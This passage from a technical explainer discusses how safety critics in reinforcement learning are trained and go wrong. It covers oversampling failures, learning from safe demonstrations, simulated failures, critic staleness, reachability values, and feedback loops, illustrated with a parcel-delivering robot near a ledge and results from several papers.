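An easier option is to keep the same data and sample the rare failures more often. If the parcel robot's 200 useful transitions fill 10% of every batch, each batch contains about 26 of them. Over 100,000 batches, the network trains on each transition about 12,800 times, compared with five times under uniform sampling.

The critic now gets a strong signal about danger, but all of it comes from the same ten falls. It can memorise their details without learning what they have in common.

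Oversampling can also distort the critic's risk estimates. On the worn patch from the earlier example, 15% of steps lead to a fall. If the program draws the steps that ended in a fall ten times as often as the others, falls make up 64% of the training samples from the patch (1.5 out of 2.35), and the critic overestimates the danger. An engineer can avoid this by oversampling every recorded step on the patch, whatever its outcome, which preserves the proportion of falls.

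Oversampling has less experimental support. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports more failures in a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart when training no longer oversampled failure data. That change also removed a second type of data, so the loss of oversampling may not fully explain the increase.

### Learning from safe behaviour alone

When violations are too harmful to cause, the only available records may be of safe behaviour. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) trains an agent on 40 human demonstrations per task, none of which incurred any cost. Its method, SafeQIL, learns one value that combines reward and safety, with no separate safety critic.

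SafeQIL uses a classifier to estimate the probability that a state belongs to the demonstrations. As that probability falls, SafeQIL gives less weight to the task reward and more to a penalty equal to the logarithm of the probability. The penalty is close to 0 for a familiar state and −4.6 for a state with a probability of 1%. SafeQIL also discourages assigning an unfamiliar state a higher value than a matched demonstration state. The agent still practises in the environment and can commit violations there, but it receives no signal identifying them as violations.

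The table shows average reward and cost per episode, with an agent that ignores safety for comparison.

| Task | Ignoring safety: reward / cost | SafeQIL: reward / cost | Human: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching goals among hazards | 27.5 / 49 | 5.3 / 34 | 11.4 / 0 |
| Circling between two boundaries | 58.8 / 392 | 27.1 / 29 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Pressing buttons with a car | 19.5 / 299 | −3.8 / 70 | 14.1 / 0 |
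| Pushing an object with a car | 1.5 / 245 | −0.6 / 57 | 7.5 / 0 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost on every task, but it remained far above the human's cost of zero. On the two car tasks, its reward was negative. The method treats familiarity as a substitute for safety, so it can't distinguish a harmless, unvisited part of the platform from the ledge that everyone avoided. Papadopoulos and Vouros acknowledge that it depends on the coverage and quality of the demonstrations, and that the classifier may be wrong in unfamiliar regions, which can make the agent either too cautious or not cautious enough.

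On the two tasks where Papadopoulos and Vouros tried two, four and eight times as many demonstrations, nearly all the methods generally did worse. They suspect that the human's driving style changed between recording sessions, so that the larger sets paired similar states with conflicting actions.

Safe-only data can also contain dangerous states labelled as safe. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a supervisor who stops a robot just before it hits an obstacle. The last recorded state counts as safe, although the robot would have crashed without the intervention. The researchers removed all violations from the data for 17 simulated tasks and trained six existing methods on the rest. The best method met the safety limit on three tasks, and two methods met it on none.

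### Simulated failures and their own shift

To fill this gap, Xue and colleagues generate failures artificially. Their method, PROCO, learns from the safe records how the environment responds to actions. It prompts a large language model to turn a written description of the safety constraint into a cost function that flags both violations and states close to one. PROCO then starts from recorded states, adds noise to the policy's actions and predicts a few steps ahead. It keeps the predicted trajectories that end in a violation and trains the critic on them.

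Adding PROCO to three of the existing methods raised the number of tasks within the safety limit from two to eight for one method, from one to 12 for another, and from none to 15 for the third. The average reward fell by half or more in each case. PROCO also still uses some real violations, because it checks the cost function against 100 unsafe transitions per task.

Xue and colleagues checked for missed hazards by comparing PROCO's ratings with those of a critic trained on plenty of unsafe data. PROCO almost never rated a state as safe when the other critic rated it as unsafe. This is encouraging, but the reference was also a learned critic, so the comparison would not reveal hazards that both missed.

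The PROCO experiments also varied the amount of real unsafe data from 10% to 100% of what was available. PROCO was much safer than the method it builds on when unsafe data were scarce. With all the data, it still improved safety but reduced reward. PROCO's safety cost rose moderately as unsafe data increased, probably because its policy partly imitates the data and so learned some unsafe actions. Records of violations are useful for training a critic but can harm a policy that copies them, so an engineer may want separate training sets for the two.

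Training on simulated failures replaces one distribution shift with another, because the simulator's dynamics can differ from the real robot's. Suppose a simulator lets the parcel robot brake at 5 metres per second squared, but the real floor allows only 4. At 2 metres per second, the robot needs 0.40 metres to stop in the simulator and 0.50 metres in reality. If the robot starts braking 0.45 metres from the ledge, a critic trained on the simulated falls rates the approach as safe, but the real robot falls off.

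Far from the ledge, the simulator's error makes no difference because the robot can stop both in simulation and in reality. The error changes the outcome only between 0.40 and 0.50 metres, in the boundary region where correct examples matter most for training the critic. The critic can therefore learn the wrong boundary even if the simulator matches reality on almost every recorded step.

Another weakness of a model learned from safe data is that it must extrapolate to predict a failure. PROCO's strongest theoretical result assumes that the true next state is always among the model's predictions, which Xue and colleagues say rarely holds in practice. Prediction errors also build up with every step. Longer predictions made the policies less safe on the navigation tasks, where the dynamics were hard to learn, but made little difference on the running and swimming tasks. Flagging states near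 a violation shortens the predictions needed and leaves a margin for error, but also produces false alarms.

Results from real hardware are limited. Cao and colleagues transferred a policy trained in simulation to a real robot arm without further training and showed the arm pushing an object around an obstacle, but they report success rates and costs only for the simulation.

### Two checks on the data

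The first check is to count independent failures by type. The parcel robot's 200 useful transitions come from only ten falls, and ten nearly identical falls from one corner are less useful than ten at different places and speeds. If one fall in ten happens while the robot is turning, ten independent falls have a 35% chance of including no turning falls (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). A 95% chance of at least one requires 29 independent falls. Those 29 may still yield only one example, so an engineer who knows of a hazard should deliberately collect failures of that type.

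The second check is to measure how densely the data cover the boundary. For the parcel robot, an engineer can divide the records into cells by speed, direction and distance from the ledge, and count the falls and escapes in each cell. A cell with both outcomes probably contains part of the boundary, although the mix may also be due to chance or to the cell being too large. If empty cells separate those with only escapes from those with only falls, the data don't show where in the gap the boundary runs, and the critic has to interpolate. In a simulator, the engineer can restart from recorded states and try several actions in each to see where the choice of action decides the outcome. A few real braking tests on a marked floor, well away from the ledge, can then show whether the simulated boundary is in the right place.

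## Keeping the critic current as the policy changes

Even a critic with good data from the boundary region can give wrong ratings, because the correct rating of an action depends on what the robot will do afterwards. Suppose the parcel robot is approaching a corner. If its policy brakes on the next step, the approach carries a risk of 0.02, and if it accelerates, the risk is 0.3. The state and the action are the same in both cases. Leaving out discounting, the correct rating for a policy that brakes with probability p is:

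Q = 0.02 × p + 0.3 × (1 − p)

With a threshold of 0.1, the filter should allow the approach only if the policy brakes at least 71% of the time. A policy that learns to take corners faster can start braking less often than that without visiting any new states. If the critic still describes the earlier policy, the resulting error is called *staleness*.

### Errors in both directions

Early in training, a robot often acts almost at random. If it accelerated on 90% of its first approaches to the corner, the risk estimated from those records is 0.27. A later policy that always brakes has a risk of 0.02, but a critic fitted to the old records would block it. Even when half the records come from the new policy, the estimate is 0.15 and the critic would still wrongly block it.

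If the data instead come from a cautious policy that always braked, the critic estimates the risk of the approach at 0.02. When a bolder policy replaces the cautious one and accelerates, the true risk is 0.3, so the critic underestimates the risk at the first move, when there is the most time to avoid the danger. The filter can still intervene one step later, when the critic rates the acceleration itself, but that rating is an extrapolation because the cautious policy never accelerated there.

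How much the old policy's behaviour matters depends on how the training program computes the critic's targets. If it uses the recorded next action, or the recorded outcome as in Ju and colleagues' classifier, the old policy's behaviour becomes part of the target. If it uses the current policy's next action, old transitions remain usable because they still show correctly where each action led, and the critic is out of date only until further training catches it up. However, the target then needs a rating for an action that may be missing from the data, which brings back extrapolation error. *MODIP* (2026), which trains policies to earn reward, avoids using the current policy's next action partly for this reason, since the policy's errors can spread into the critic.

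### SQRL's choice of training policies

Srinivasan and colleagues take the next action from recorded rollouts, so they had to choose which policies' rollouts to use. They argue that training on all past experience would make the critic too pessimistic. A random early policy may follow a cautious action with a reckless one, and the critic then rates the cautious action as dangerous. But the critic also needs varied experience that includes unsafe situations.

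One solution is to train the critic on data from policies that it already constrains. The recorded behaviour after a safe action is then usually cautious, so the training target reflects how the robot acts with the filter on. In the corner example, the filter blocks the acceleration and the robot brakes. A rating of 0.02 for approaching the corner is therefore correct even under a bold policy, as long as the critic rates the acceleration correctly.

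SQRL keeps two stores of data during pre-training. A large one holds past experience for training the policy, and a smaller one holds rollouts from the latest filtered policies for training the critic. To keep the smaller store informative, SQRL favors actions with a predicted risk just below the threshold, so the robot keeps testing that boundary.

This does not fully prevent the critic from going out of date. Srinivasan and colleagues describe a safety layer that can adapt alongside the policy, but their pseudocode for fine-tuning updates only the policy and the penalty weights. With a frozen critic, a new policy can pass the filter at every step and still be riskier than the critic's ratings indicate, because it picks actions near the threshold more often than the pre-training policies did. The main experiments compare whole methods, so they don't isolate the effect of the choice of training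 policies.

### Recent data, reweighting and extra updates

An engineer can go further and train only on data from the current policy. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) does this, collecting new trajectories in every training epoch and updating its cost critics on them. This makes violations even scarcer in the training data. If the parcel robot falls once per 1,000 episodes, a store of the latest 100 episodes has about a 90% chance of containing no falls. A network trained on such data for long enough may lose what it learned from earlier falls.

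Importance weighting keeps the old data but changes how much each record counts. Each record's weight is the probability of its action under the new policy divided by the probability under the old one. Suppose the old policy braked at the corner 90% of the time and the new one brakes 20% of the time. Each braking record gets a weight of 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, and each acceleration record gets a weight of 0.8/0.1, or 8. The weighted average risk is 0.244, which exactly matches the new policy's average risk.

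The estimate is also much noisier, because most of it now depends on a tenth of the records. By the usual formula for effective sample size, 100 weighted records are about as informative as 16 records from the new policy. Weights multiply along a trajectory, so five such accelerations in a row have a combined weight of 32,768. If the old policy never accelerated, the records contain no outcomes of accelerating to reweight.

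A training program can also run more critic updates between policy updates. The critic needs them because its targets come from a slowly updated copy of itself. If each update moves the copy 0.5% of the way towards the critic, halving the gap between them takes about 140 updates, and the correction must also pass back through the earlier steps one at a time. To check for this delay, an engineer can freeze the policy and keep training the critic. If the ratings of recent state-action pairs drift in a consistent direction, the critic had probably not caught up with the policy.

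*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) analyses a fast safety critic paired with a slowly changing policy. The theory requires the ratio of the policy's learning rate to the critic's to shrink towards zero, so that the policy is almost fixed while the critic learns. Even then, a tiny change in the values can alter which action ranks highest. The robot may switch from braking to accelerating in one update, and the correct rating jumps from 0.02 to 0.3. The proof allows for such jumps, but it covers only lookup tables and makes further assumptions about the critic and its starting point. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the strict guarantee doesn't carry over to neural networks.

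Another option is to give the critic a description of the policy as an extra input, as *Functional Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (2025) does for reward critics. The input then changes with the policy, so the critic's estimate can change immediately. But the critic must generalise to policies it has never seen as well as to new states and actions.

### Limiting each policy step

If the policy changes only slightly at each update, the critic has less to relearn. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held et al., 2017), which introduced the CPO algorithm, derives a bound on how far such a step can push the cost over its limit.

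Write J(π) for the expected discounted total cost of a policy π. The *advantage* A(s,a) is the amount by which taking action a in state s raises the expected future cost above the policy's average in that state. For an old policy π and a new policy π′, the change in cost is exactly:

J(π′) − J(π) = E[A(s,a)] / (1 − γ)

Here A is the advantage under the old policy, but the average is over the states and actions of the new one. A critic for the old policy can estimate A, but there are no samples yet from the states the new policy will visit, so CPO uses states visited by the old policy. In the update as *TRC* (2023) presents it, importance weights correct for the new policy's choice of actions but not for the change in states.

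To bound the remaining error, let D be the total variation distance between the policies, roughly the share of decisions on which they differ, averaged over the old policy's states. One different decision can change every later state, so the discounted frequencies of the states can differ by up to 2γD/(1 − γ) in total. Let ε be the largest average advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state. Multiplying the difference in frequencies by ε, and by the 1/(1 − γ) from the exact formula, gives:

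error ≤ 2 × γ × ε × D / (1 − γ)²

CPO limits the step through another measure, the average KL divergence between the action probabilities of the two policies, which must stay below δ. Pinsker's inequality implies that D is then at most √(δ/2), so the new policy's cost satisfies:

J(π′) ≤ limit + √(2δ) × γ × ε / (1 − γ)²

With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the added term is about 14. If every unsafe step has a penalty of 1 and the robot can remain unsafe, the discounted total can reach 100, so the bound still rules out some totals. For a violation that ends the episode, J is a discounted probability and can't exceed 1, so a bound of 14 is uninformative. Reducing the term to 0.1 with ε unchanged would require a δ about 20,000 times smaller. Achiam and colleagues recognise that the fully guaranteed version of their update would take steps too small to be practical.

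The average over states can also stay small when the policy changes a lot in one state. Suppose the robot is at the corner in one step out of 300, and its probability of accelerating there rises from 2% to 80%. The KL divergence at the corner is about 2.6, but it adds less than 0.009 to the average. The update can therefore satisfy a limit of 0.01 while the correct rating of the approach rises from about 0.03 to 0.24.

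Small steps may still help, because the bound describes the worst case. At the old policy, CPO's approximation has the same value and slope as the true cost, as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) also notes. Near that policy, the error therefore shrinks roughly with the square of the step size.

Achiam and colleagues trained simulated robots to run in circles or gather objects under a safety constraint. CPO kept costs close to the limit, while a method that gradually adjusted its Lagrange multiplier sometimes overshot. Both methods limited the policy step in the same way, so the comparison shows the benefit of recomputing the multiplier at each update, not the benefit of small steps. Small steps also don't remove other errors in the critic. Gao and colleagues found that CPO's critic underestimated cost throughout training. Some later methods combine a step limit with a critic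 trained to overestimate danger.

### Values for the safest possible policy

A critic can avoid depending on the task policy altogether if it estimates whether *any* policy could keep the robot safe. This idea comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method in control theory for finding the states from which a system can avoid failure. It starts from a safety margin h(s), which is negative in failure states. For the parcel robot, h can be the distance to the ledge in metres. The value V(s) is the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it acts as safely as possible from now on. *CrossSafe* (2026) gives the Bellman equation as:

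V(s) = min{ h(s), max V(s′) }

The maximum is over the available actions, each leading to its own next state s′. A higher value means more safety, the opposite of a risk estimate. If the robot travels at 2 metres per second and needs 0.50 metres to stop, its value at 0.80 metres from the ledge is 0.30. At 0.45 metres the value is −0.05, because the robot would go 5 centimetres over the edge even under full braking.

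The equation doesn't include the task policy, so the correct values stay the same when that policy changes. Transitions from reckless early behaviour remain useful because training the critic requires only a record of where each action led. The approach to the corner counts as safe because the robot could still brake. But this protects the robot only if a filter will block the acceleration and a fallback will apply the brakes. The value doesn't provide that protection if it is used only as a penalty during training.

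To learn these values from experience, Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, connected reachability with Q-learning. The equation above doesn't have a unique solution. If no margin is ever below −10, for example, a critic that outputs −10 everywhere satisfies it. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, describe the discounted update that solves this problem:

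Q(s,a) ← (1 − γ) × h(s) + γ × min{ h(s), max Q(s′,a′) }

The discount factor γ acts as the probability that the episode continues. When γ is below 1, the exact equation has a single solution, and repeated updates of a lookup table converge to it under standard conditions.

Discounting also mixes the current margin into the value, which can hide a danger. The robot at 0.45 metres can't stop in time, but with ten updates per second, full braking and γ = 0.95, its discounted value is about +0.003, so it is classed as safe. With γ = 0.99 the value is −0.04, and the robot is correctly classed as unsafe. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) criticises some discounted versions for changing what the reachability value means, and proposes an equation that preserves that meaning.

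When actions are continuous, the program can't compare them all, so it usually trains a fallback policy to propose the safest one. The critic's values then depend on how good that policy is. As Rao and colleagues note, the states from which a particular policy stays safe are a subset of those from which some policy could. A poor fallback policy therefore makes recoverable states look unsafe, which causes false alarms. Noise in the critic, by contrast, makes states look safer than they are, because choosing the action with the highest estimated safety or lowest estimated cost favours actions whose safety is overestimated or whose cost is underestimated.

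The values depend on the dynamics, so a critic trained in the simulator that overstates the robot's braking would misplace the boundary here too. The task policy can still cause errors by taking the robot into poorly covered states. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, adds that learning these values takes many samples, that networks can forget what they learned, and that handling random disturbances requires an additional model or a disturbance policy. Hsu and colleagues treat their learned solution as an "untrusted oracle" and supervise it with a model-based controller. Conformal correction of the threshold is another option.

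A method with "reachability" in its name can still have a critic that depends on the task policy. *λ-Reachability* (2026), for example, writes the discounted equation for a fixed policy, and such a critic can become stale when the policy changes. A critic depends on the task policy if its target uses the current policy's action rather than a maximum over actions.

### Experiments comparing the two definitions

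In *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*, Hsu, Ren and colleagues (2022) compared a reachability critic with critics trained as in SQRL and Recovery RL. They report that their system, which pairs the reachability critic with a separate fallback policy, was safer in training and testing than one with a risk-based critic. But their critic learned from a graded margin that also reflects near-failures, while the others received only a binary signal for violations. This denser signal, they explain, helps the critic learn, so the safety advantage may have little to do with which policy the critic's definition refers to.

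Two experiments from 2026 favour methods built around the task policy. Rao and colleagues trained a policy together with a critic of its own safety on 11 simulated tasks in which an adversary disturbed the robot. Its average cost was at most 0.03 on every task. An alternative that switched to a fallback near the boundary had costs of up to 0.35 and earned less reward on ten of the tasks. However, Rao's policy learned to account for safety during training, which would help it under either definition of the critic.

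In *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the task policy fixed. A robot hand had to move an object through a series of target poses without dropping it. One filter learned small corrections to this policy's actions and was rewarded for every step without a drop and penalized for large corrections. The alternatives used a reachability critic and a learned fallback. The table shows results for a simulated rubber duck, with 50 goals in each of 1,024 runs. A run without a drop counts as 500 seconds in the last column.

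| Filter | Goals reached | Goals with a drop | Mean time to first drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 9.1% | 154 s |
| Corrections learned for this policy | 91.3% | 4.5% | 266 s |
| Reachability, smallest acceptable change | 82.0% | 4.8% | 230 s |
| Reachability, full switch to fallback | 79.3% | 8.2% | 154 s |

The filter with learned corrections halved the drops with almost no loss in task performance. The reachability filter with the fewest drops was almost as safe but reached nine percentage points fewer goals, and switching fully to the fallback barely reduced drops. Making a filter independent of the task policy therefore doesn't ensure that the filter is accurate or its fallback competent. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the critic's definition, because the filters also differed in their training algorithms and how they intervened. A cleaner test would change only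 the next action in the critic's target and keep the data, margin, network and filter the same.

Chuang and colleagues also froze the task policy before training the filter, so they never tested a filter on a policy that had changed since the filter was trained. Training a filter for their hand takes about four hours, compared with 28 to 30 hours for the task policy on most objects. An engineer who updates the policy occasionally can therefore retrain the filter each time, but if a robot keeps learning while it works, its policy changes too often for this.

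## How acting on the critic hides or exposes its errors

A robot that keeps learning while it works also produces its critic's next training data, and the critic influences what those data contain. The loop has four steps:

1. The critic rates the actions that the policy proposes. The filter and the risk penalty steer the robot away from those rated too risky.
2. The actions that remain determine which states the robot visits.
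3. The robot records what happens in those states, including any violations.
4. The critic trains on these records, and its new ratings shape the next round.

The records never show what would have happened after a blocked action. Whether the loop corrects an error therefore depends on the error's direction.

### Two wrong ratings

Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and the critic is wrong about two parts of the parcel robot's platform. Region A is completely safe, but the critic estimates the risk of entering it at 0.4. Region B has a loose panel, and half of all entries end in a fall, but the critic estimates the risk at 0.02.

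The filter blocks every attempt to enter A, so the robot never collects data there and the rating of 0.4 stays uncorrected.

The robot enters B freely, and the critic learns from the falls. The number of falls before the filter closes B depends on how fast the critic's rating responds. If the critic treats its rating of 0.02 like a record of 50 entries with one fall, then after ten real entries with five falls the rating is (1 + 5) / (50 + 10) = 0.1. The sixth fall pushes the rating over the threshold, and the filter closes B. The rating then stays just above 0.1, although the true risk is 0.5. If an engineer later raises the threshold to 0.15, the robot will go back in and fall again.

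Online learning therefore corrects misses, but with accidents along the way, and it can leave false alarms in place permanently or create new ones. Suppose entering region C has an acceptable risk of 0.05, and the critic sets its rating to the share of falls in the first ten entries. With a 9% chance, the robot falls two or more times, which would put the rating at 0.2 or higher and permanently stop the robot from entering C. If it doesn't fall at all, the rating is 0, which is too low, but the robot keeps entering C and later falls correct the rating.

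If the critic is a neural network, training on records from nearby states can still change A's rating even if the robot never visits A. The filter may also occasionally let the robot enter A if it picks the least risky action when every candidate action is rated above the threshold.

False alarms were a practical problem in SQRL. Srinivasan and colleagues report that early in training the critic predicted that most actions would fail and rejected most of the safe ones. SQRL tries actions rated just below the threshold, which can expose a miss rated at 0.09, but testing region A's rating of 0.4 would require trying actions rated above the threshold.

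When the critic overestimates an action's cost, the policy tends to avoid that action. This leaves the false alarm uncorrected, but Gao and colleagues note that it also makes the overestimate spread less through the critic's updates.

### Learning from accepted actions only

Learning theorists call this kind of feedback *apple tasting*. A learner receives apples one at a time and either tastes or discards each one. It learns whether an apple is rotten only by tasting it. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one both count as mistakes.

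*Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) analyzes how mistakes accumulate over T apples when one rule from a known set sorts them perfectly. Depending on the set, the best learner's expected number of mistakes stays constant, grows with √T or grows in proportion to T. The √T case doesn't occur when the learner sees the answer after every decision.

Two apple-tasting examples show the asymmetry. If exactly one kind of apple is rotten, the learner can taste everything and make at most one mistake. If exactly one kind is good and the learner doesn't know which, its mistakes over T rounds grow with √T, although it could make at most one if it always saw the answer. The theory counts both kinds of mistake equally, whereas a robot's operator would usually accept many needless stops to avoid one fall. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) lets the learner choose which item to judge next,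 much as a robot chooses where to go, but the learner still gets no feedback on the items it rejects.

One way to find a critic's false alarms is to allow a random sample of the actions it rejects. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) applies the same idea to a classifier that predicts when a heuristic's answer is wrong, where the correct answer is available only through a query. A random check there requires one extra query, but on a robot it may cause a fall. Suppose the filter has blocked 10,000 actions, of which 80% were safe and the rest each had a 0.5 probability of causing a fall. Allowing a random 1% would reveal 80 false alarms and cause about 10 falls. Running the tests in a simulator or at low speed makes the falls less harmful, but the results are useful only if they carry over to normal operation.

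### How reward selects the misses

So far, the robot has entered region B by chance. A policy trained for reward will seek B out if going there pays.

Suppose there are 100 routes across the platform, of which 90 are safe and ten are dangerous shortcuts along the ledge. The critic classifies 99 of them correctly, accepting all the safe routes and rejecting nine of the shortcuts. Only one of the 91 accepted routes is dangerous, but if it is faster than every safe route, the policy learns to take it every time.

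This happens because reward and danger are linked in the example. If speed were unrelated to danger, the fastest accepted route would be the dangerous one in only 1 of 91 cases. Reward and danger are also linked in many real tasks. Stachowicz and Levine (2024), who train a small off-road car in *RACER*, point out that driving as fast as possible means operating at the edge of what is safe. Gao and colleagues describe the same selection in constrained reinforcement learning. When the critic underestimates cost, high-reward actions that violate the constraint look safe, so the policy picks them.

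This selection differs from drift into new states. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) gives an example of drift, in which a cart has to balance a pole while moving to a goal. One policy seeks the goal and another keeps the cart safe. The goal-seeking policy has a different objective, so it moves into states that the safety policy rarely visited in pre-training. In one episode, the system switched to the safety policy before the mistake but still failed.

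Drift alone exposes the robot to both misses and false alarms without favouring either. Selection favours misses, and can do so even in familiar states. An engineer can separate the two effects in a simulator by comparing the policy's actions with randomly sampled actions that the critic accepts in the same states. If both groups contain a similar share of misses, drift is the more likely problem, and more data from those states should help. If the policy's actions contain a much higher share, this suggests selection, and the critic's average accuracy then overstates how safe the robot is.

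### Violations that fail to correct the critic

An accident doesn't guarantee that the critic's error will be corrected. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives a counterexample with two actions and a cost limit of zero. The safe action has a reward of 0 and a cost of 0, and the unsafe action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The learned cost model has no example of the unsafe action's cost, so it predicts a cost of 0 for both actions.

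The policy chooses the unsafe action, and each real violation raises the Lagrange multiplier. But the multiplier only weights the predicted costs, which are the same for the safe and unsafe actions, so raising it does not change the policy's choice. The multiplier grows without limit while the violations continue. To correct the policy, the violations have to enter the cost model's training data and be frequent enough to change its predictions. A multiplier that keeps rising while the predicted cost stays flat is a sign of this problem.

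A critic can also start missing a danger again after the error has been corrected. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) showed this with standard deep Q-learning, which learns how much reward to expect from each action. Once the agent avoids a danger, its new records contain no examples of it. A store of limited size eventually discards the old examples, and in a store that keeps everything they become a tiny share of the data. The network then forgets the danger, and the policy can drift back to it. On simple test problems, the agents kept returning to catastrophic states for as long as they trained.

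Lipton and colleagues added a second network that predicts whether a catastrophe is near, and its output reduces the agent's reward estimates. Half of the network's training examples come from a permanent store of states that preceded a catastrophe. This oversampling makes the output a warning score rather than a calibrated probability. On simple problems, the agents learned to avoid catastrophes indefinitely. In the Atari game Asteroids, where a catastrophe meant losing a life, they earned more reward and had fewer catastrophes.

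The paper also limits how much the penalty can reduce reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the second network is accurate, the average loss is at most λ × ε, where λ is the weight of the penalty and ε is the probability that the best policy visits the danger zone. The guarantee is useful when the best policy stays well away from danger, but ε may be large for a car that has to drive at its limit.

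### COX-Q and the cost of optimism

Some agents explore by choosing actions whose reward could plausibly be higher than the average estimate. This *optimistic exploration* speeds up learning, but it can lead the agent to actions with high rewards and underestimated costs. Li and colleagues designed COX-Q to limit the cost of such exploration while the agent collects data.

COX-Q shifts the policy's usual action towards higher estimated reward where the estimated cost is within the limit. Where the estimated cost is over the limit, it looks for a direction that improves both estimates, or at least makes neither worse.

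COX-Q then calculates how far to move. If the cost limit is 10, the estimated cost is 8 and that estimate rises by 4 per unit moved, the shift can be at most (10 − 8) / 4 = 0.5 units. If the estimate is already over the limit and would rise further, the shift is zero. COX-Q also reduces the largest permitted shift when recent measured costs exceed the limit.

The cost estimates come from *quantile critics*, which predict a range of possible future costs instead of a single average. On the speed-limit tasks, COX-Q pools several critics' predictions and drops the lowest to counter underestimating the cost.

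Li and colleagues tested COX-Q on four simulated robots with a speed limit, using ten random seeds. The agents were allowed to exceed the speed limit on 5 of every 1,000 steps. Exploring with COX-Q or with ORAC, an earlier optimistic method, led to more violations during training than using the quantile critics alone, but COX-Q kept them near or below the allowance. Its violations in tests quickly fell to almost zero.

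On the navigation tasks, the exploration method mattered little, partly because reward and cost conflicted in fewer than 10% of cases early in training.

The third test was simulated driving, with one training run per method in each of three traffic scenarios. The table shows totals across the scenarios, with 2,000 test drives in each. CAL does not use optimistic exploration, and ORAC uses the same type of quantile critics as COX-Q.

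| Method | Unsafe events in training | Test collisions | Test drives that ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAL | 3,958 | 245 | 19 |
| ORAC | 10,641 | 143 | 985 |
| COX-Q | 4,582 | 132 | 5 |

ORAC had more than twice as many unsafe events in training as COX-Q but did no better in testing, so more accidents in training don't necessarily produce a better policy. CAL had the fewest accidents in training but the most collisions in testing. Its critics also differ from COX-Q's, so the exploration method may not explain the gap between the two. With a single run per scenario, small differences could be chance.

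COX-Q's step limit relies on the same cost estimates that may be wrong. In region B, where the rating is 0.02, COX-Q would allow plenty of exploration. Li and colleagues say that the method assumes accurate cost estimates and can't effectively control the cost of data collection early in training if the critics are unreliable.

### Expanding from a safe start

Another approach starts with behaviour known to be safe and widens it gradually. RACER starts its car at low speed and raises the speed limit only as a group of critics' estimates for faster driving become less uncertain. Early mistakes therefore happen at low speed, where they do less damage.

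In simulation, Stachowicz and Levine counted rollovers over 250,000 steps, averaged over five runs. RACER rolled over 69 times on flat ground and 100 times on bumpy ground, compared with 245 and 265 for an agent with a safety critic like SQRL's. Without the gradual speed limit, RACER's counts rose to 108 and 152. The comparison may understate what a safety critic can do, because this one was not pre-trained on unsafe data. On a real one-tenth-scale car, RACER failed twice in training, both times at or below 2 metres per second. A standard learning method failed four times, twice above that speed. RACER depends on the engineer knowing which actions are cautious, and it benefits from low-speed experience that carries over to higher speeds.

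Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, measured how much safe territory such a process never lets the agent enter. Their method, SEE, uses a model that lists every possible outcome of each action. It allows an action only if the agent can stay safe whichever outcome occurs. Data from the allowed zone then rule out some outcomes beyond it, which enlarges the zone, and the process repeats until nothing changes.

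SEE can use data from inside the zone to judge actions outside it only if similar actions have similar results. It therefore assumes a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how much the outcome can change per unit of change in the state or action. Suppose one push leaves the robot 0.3 metres from the ledge, and a second push differs from it by 0.1 units. With L = 2, the outcomes differ by at most 0.2 metres, so the second push can't send the robot over the edge. With L = 4, they could differ by 0.4 metres, so SEE can't rule out a fall.

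Yang and colleagues tested this on small simulated control problems with no randomness. In the simplest one, the true constant was 1.73. With L set to 1.73 or 1.90, SEE opened the entire safe zone, but with L set to 2.00 it opened only about 1%. On a pendulum, it opened about 52% of the safe zone with the default settings, perhaps partly because the algorithm is approximate. SEE caused no violations, but it needs a starting zone known to be safe.

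When the true constant is unknown, Yang and colleagues suggest starting with a high value and gradually lowering it, but never below the true one. A value that is too high can keep the agent out of most of the safe zone, while one that is too low can let it enter a hazard. Data from inside the safe zone can help estimate the constant, but they can't rule out a sharper change just beyond the zone's edge.

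## Training a critic to overestimate danger

An engineer without a safe starting zone or Lipschitz constant can still make the critic cautious by training it to overestimate danger. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) did this in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* by adding one term to the critic's training loss. Their method needs only a signal that marks each failure.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues adapted conservative Q-learning, a method for learning reward values from a fixed dataset. Overestimating reward is the harmful error in that setting, so the method lowers the values of actions that the policy favours but the data lack. For a safety critic the harmful error is underestimating danger, so they reversed the sign of the adjustment to raise the critic's estimates.

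### The loss term by term

Training minimises this loss:

loss = ½ × E[(Q(s,a) − T)²] + α × (E[Q(s,a)] − E[Q(s,ã)])

The first term is the usual squared difference between the critic's rating of a stored state-action pair and its target T. The second contains two averages over the same stored states. E[Q(s,ã)] is the average rating of actions ã that the current policy proposes there. It has a minus sign, so training reduces the loss by raising these ratings. E[Q(s,a)] is the average rating of the recorded actions, and training lowers it. The weight α sets the strength of both effects.

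The squared error keeps the values of recorded actions near their targets. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, calls this anchoring and explains that, with a well-chosen α, the extra term mostly changes the values of actions outside the data.

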